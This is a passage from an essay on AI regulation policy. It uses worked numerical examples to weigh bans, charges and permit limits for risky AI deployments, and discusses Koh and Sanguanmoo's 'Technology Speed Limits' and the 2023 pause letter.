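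Competition can also make a system worth far more to its developer than to society. Suppose winning a race would bring the developer $10bn, of which $8bn would come at its rivals' expense. The system is then worth $2bn to society, and its expected harm is $5bn. The developer would pay a $5bn charge and go ahead, and society would lose $3bn. A ban prevents this loss without requiring the regulator to work out how much of the developer's gain comes from rivals.

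A ban may also appeal to regulators who don't want to put a price on human survival, but banning a system still implies one. If a regulator forbids a system worth $1bn because of a one-in-a-million chance that the system would cause extinction, the regulator has in effect valued survival at $1,000tn or more.

### The cost of a limit

Limits are most costly when a technology is very useful and the regulator doesn't know it. Suppose a deployment has benefits of $10bn a year, care costs $300m, and expected harm with care is $500m. The regulator estimates the harm at $5bn, ten times too high, and the benefits at only $3bn. It therefore forbids the deployment, and society loses $9.2bn a year in net benefits.

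If the regulator made the same mistakes but used a charge, the developer would pay $5bn, deploy with care and keep $4.7bn. Society would still gain $9.2bn, because the charge only moves money from the developer to the state. A charge lets the developer act on what it knows about the value of its system. This doesn't protect against the regulator's mistakes if the regulator's estimate of harm exceeds the system's true value, or if most of that value goes to users who don't pay for it.

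Limits also affect who profits. If the regulator gives permits to existing developers, those developers can set high prices because deployment is scarce. A charge or an auction of the permits would bring some of that money to the state. Permit holders would have a reason to lobby against raising the limit.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly against early legislation, because people forecast technology badly and early laws can lead to biased enforcement and to industry influence over regulators. It favors letting the law develop through court decisions. This approach is reasonable for harms that are small enough to learn from and that developers can pay for. But a court can't correct a developer's incentives when the first serious accident causes more harm than the developer could ever pay for.

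Koh and Sanguanmoo don't support every limit either. They accept that regulators can be too strict, as critics say of drug trials, or too lax. In *Technology Speed Limits*, dated June 2026, they write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a lot by building them. That learning was a real benefit, and a pause would have delayed it. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence that a pause was premature, since by their account people should expect a quiet period even if a rare disaster is coming.
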